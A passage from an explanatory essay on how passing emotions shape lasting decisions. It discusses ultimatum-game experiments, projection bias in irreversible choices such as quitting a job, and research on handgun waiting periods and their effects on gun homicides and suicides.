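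They also found that students who had rejected the first offer made fairer offers later, and that the film had no detectable further effect once they took this into account. But students who had always cared about fairness would both reject unfair offers and make fair ones, so this doesn't show that the first decision caused the later ones. Watching the firing and writing about something similar may also have kept unfairness on students' minds after their anger had faded. To test this, an experimenter could have some students watch the film but skip the first game. A group that watched a neutral film would also help, because the difference may have come from happiness making students less fair.

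Other studies support the first step. Petit (2009), in *Emotions et décision économique dans le jeu de l'ultimatum*, also used film clips and found that people rejected more unfair offers after clips that aroused anger or indignation than after cheerful ones. Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term fluctuations in incidental happiness and economic decision-making*, followed people watching an American football game in a sports bar. Events in the game changed their happiness, which affected their choices about giving, buying, risk and trust.

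The claim of a lasting effect depends on the later games, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated them. Andrade and Ariely cite a study by Anastasiya Pocheptsova and Nathan Novemsky in which a passing mood influenced later choices only when people had evaluated the object during the mood. This fits the idea that a feeling has a lasting effect through the judgments people make while they feel it. They also cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which arbitrary numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and people's later bids were consistent with their earlier ones. But Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Fudenberg, Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they repeated this experiment. The lasting effect of emotion therefore needs an independent test.

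If the effect is real, the woman's anger can matter even if she doesn't resign on Tuesday. She might angrily turn down a project, and in the summer remember this as the moment she stopped caring about the job. She would be wrong if she had really been reacting to a bad night's sleep. But she is angry about her manager, while the film had nothing to do with the students' game, so her refusal may reveal something true about what she wants.

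### Acts that cannot be undone

If the woman mistakenly stays, she can still resign next week, but if she mistakenly resigns and her employer accepts, she may not be able to get her job back. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in buying something durable, such as a tent. A shopper's enthusiasm for the tent varies from day to day, and she can buy it on any day but can't return it. If she correctly predicted its average value to her, her mood in the shop wouldn't matter. With projection bias, she buys it on the first day when her enthusiasm makes it seem worth the price. Her doubts on earlier days don't prevent this, because she can still buy later.

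The woman may stay calm in almost every meeting and still quit her job in one, much as an addict can resist almost every craving and still lapse. If she could return to her job as easily as she left it, each bad meeting would keep her away for only a few days.

Sometimes a person can't undo a refusal. If a recruiter's offer to a woman expires at midnight, a brief fear of change could lead her to turn down a job she would have been glad to have.

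Loewenstein and colleagues extend the argument to marriage, divorce, having children and suicide. They cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, whose will to live fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours. But calm or healthy people can also mispredict what they will want. In another study they cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept gruelling chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42% of cancer patients. A healthy person who makes a binding decision about future treatment may therefore refuse something she would later want.

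### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives an urge time to pass before a person can act on it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied American laws that make people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. They used every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with those in other states. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides.

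States that adopt such laws may differ from others in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides, and found no significant change in homicides without guns. They controlled for the background checks that the same law required, but acknowledge that they couldn't control for every other factor, such as changes in policing.

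These results suggest that delay saves lives, but they don't show exactly how. A buyer's anger may fade during the wait, or he may stay angry but lose his opportunity to use the gun. Other people may never try to buy one because they know they would have to wait.

The evidence on suicide is more mixed. Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7% to 11% over the full study period, but this result didn't hold up when they allowed each state to have its own trend. Some of their estimates also suggested that other methods partly replaced guns. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah and Compta, 2021) found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides among men by 1.3 per 100,000.

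ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, which estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Since nearly half of American suicides involve a gun, a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by about 2.5% if nobody switched methods. The estimated fall of 2% is close to that, so most of the people whom the delay kept from using a gun probably did not kill themselves in another way, although the figures are too rough to be sure. A research review described in Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes* found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides.

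Other laws let people cancel certain purchases within a few days. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that this protects buyers from projection bias and gives sellers less reason to stir up enthusiasm, but they derive these benefits from their model and don't measure them. A right to cancel may protect people less than a delay before the purchase would, because people value things more once they own them. In one experiment they cite, people who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while those without one would pay $1.85.

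The woman could write her resignation letter on Tuesday and wait until Friday to decide whether to send it. If she still wants to leave, the delay means three more days with her manager. But she should choose a Friday without a meeting, since waiting gives her little protection if she is angry again when she decides.
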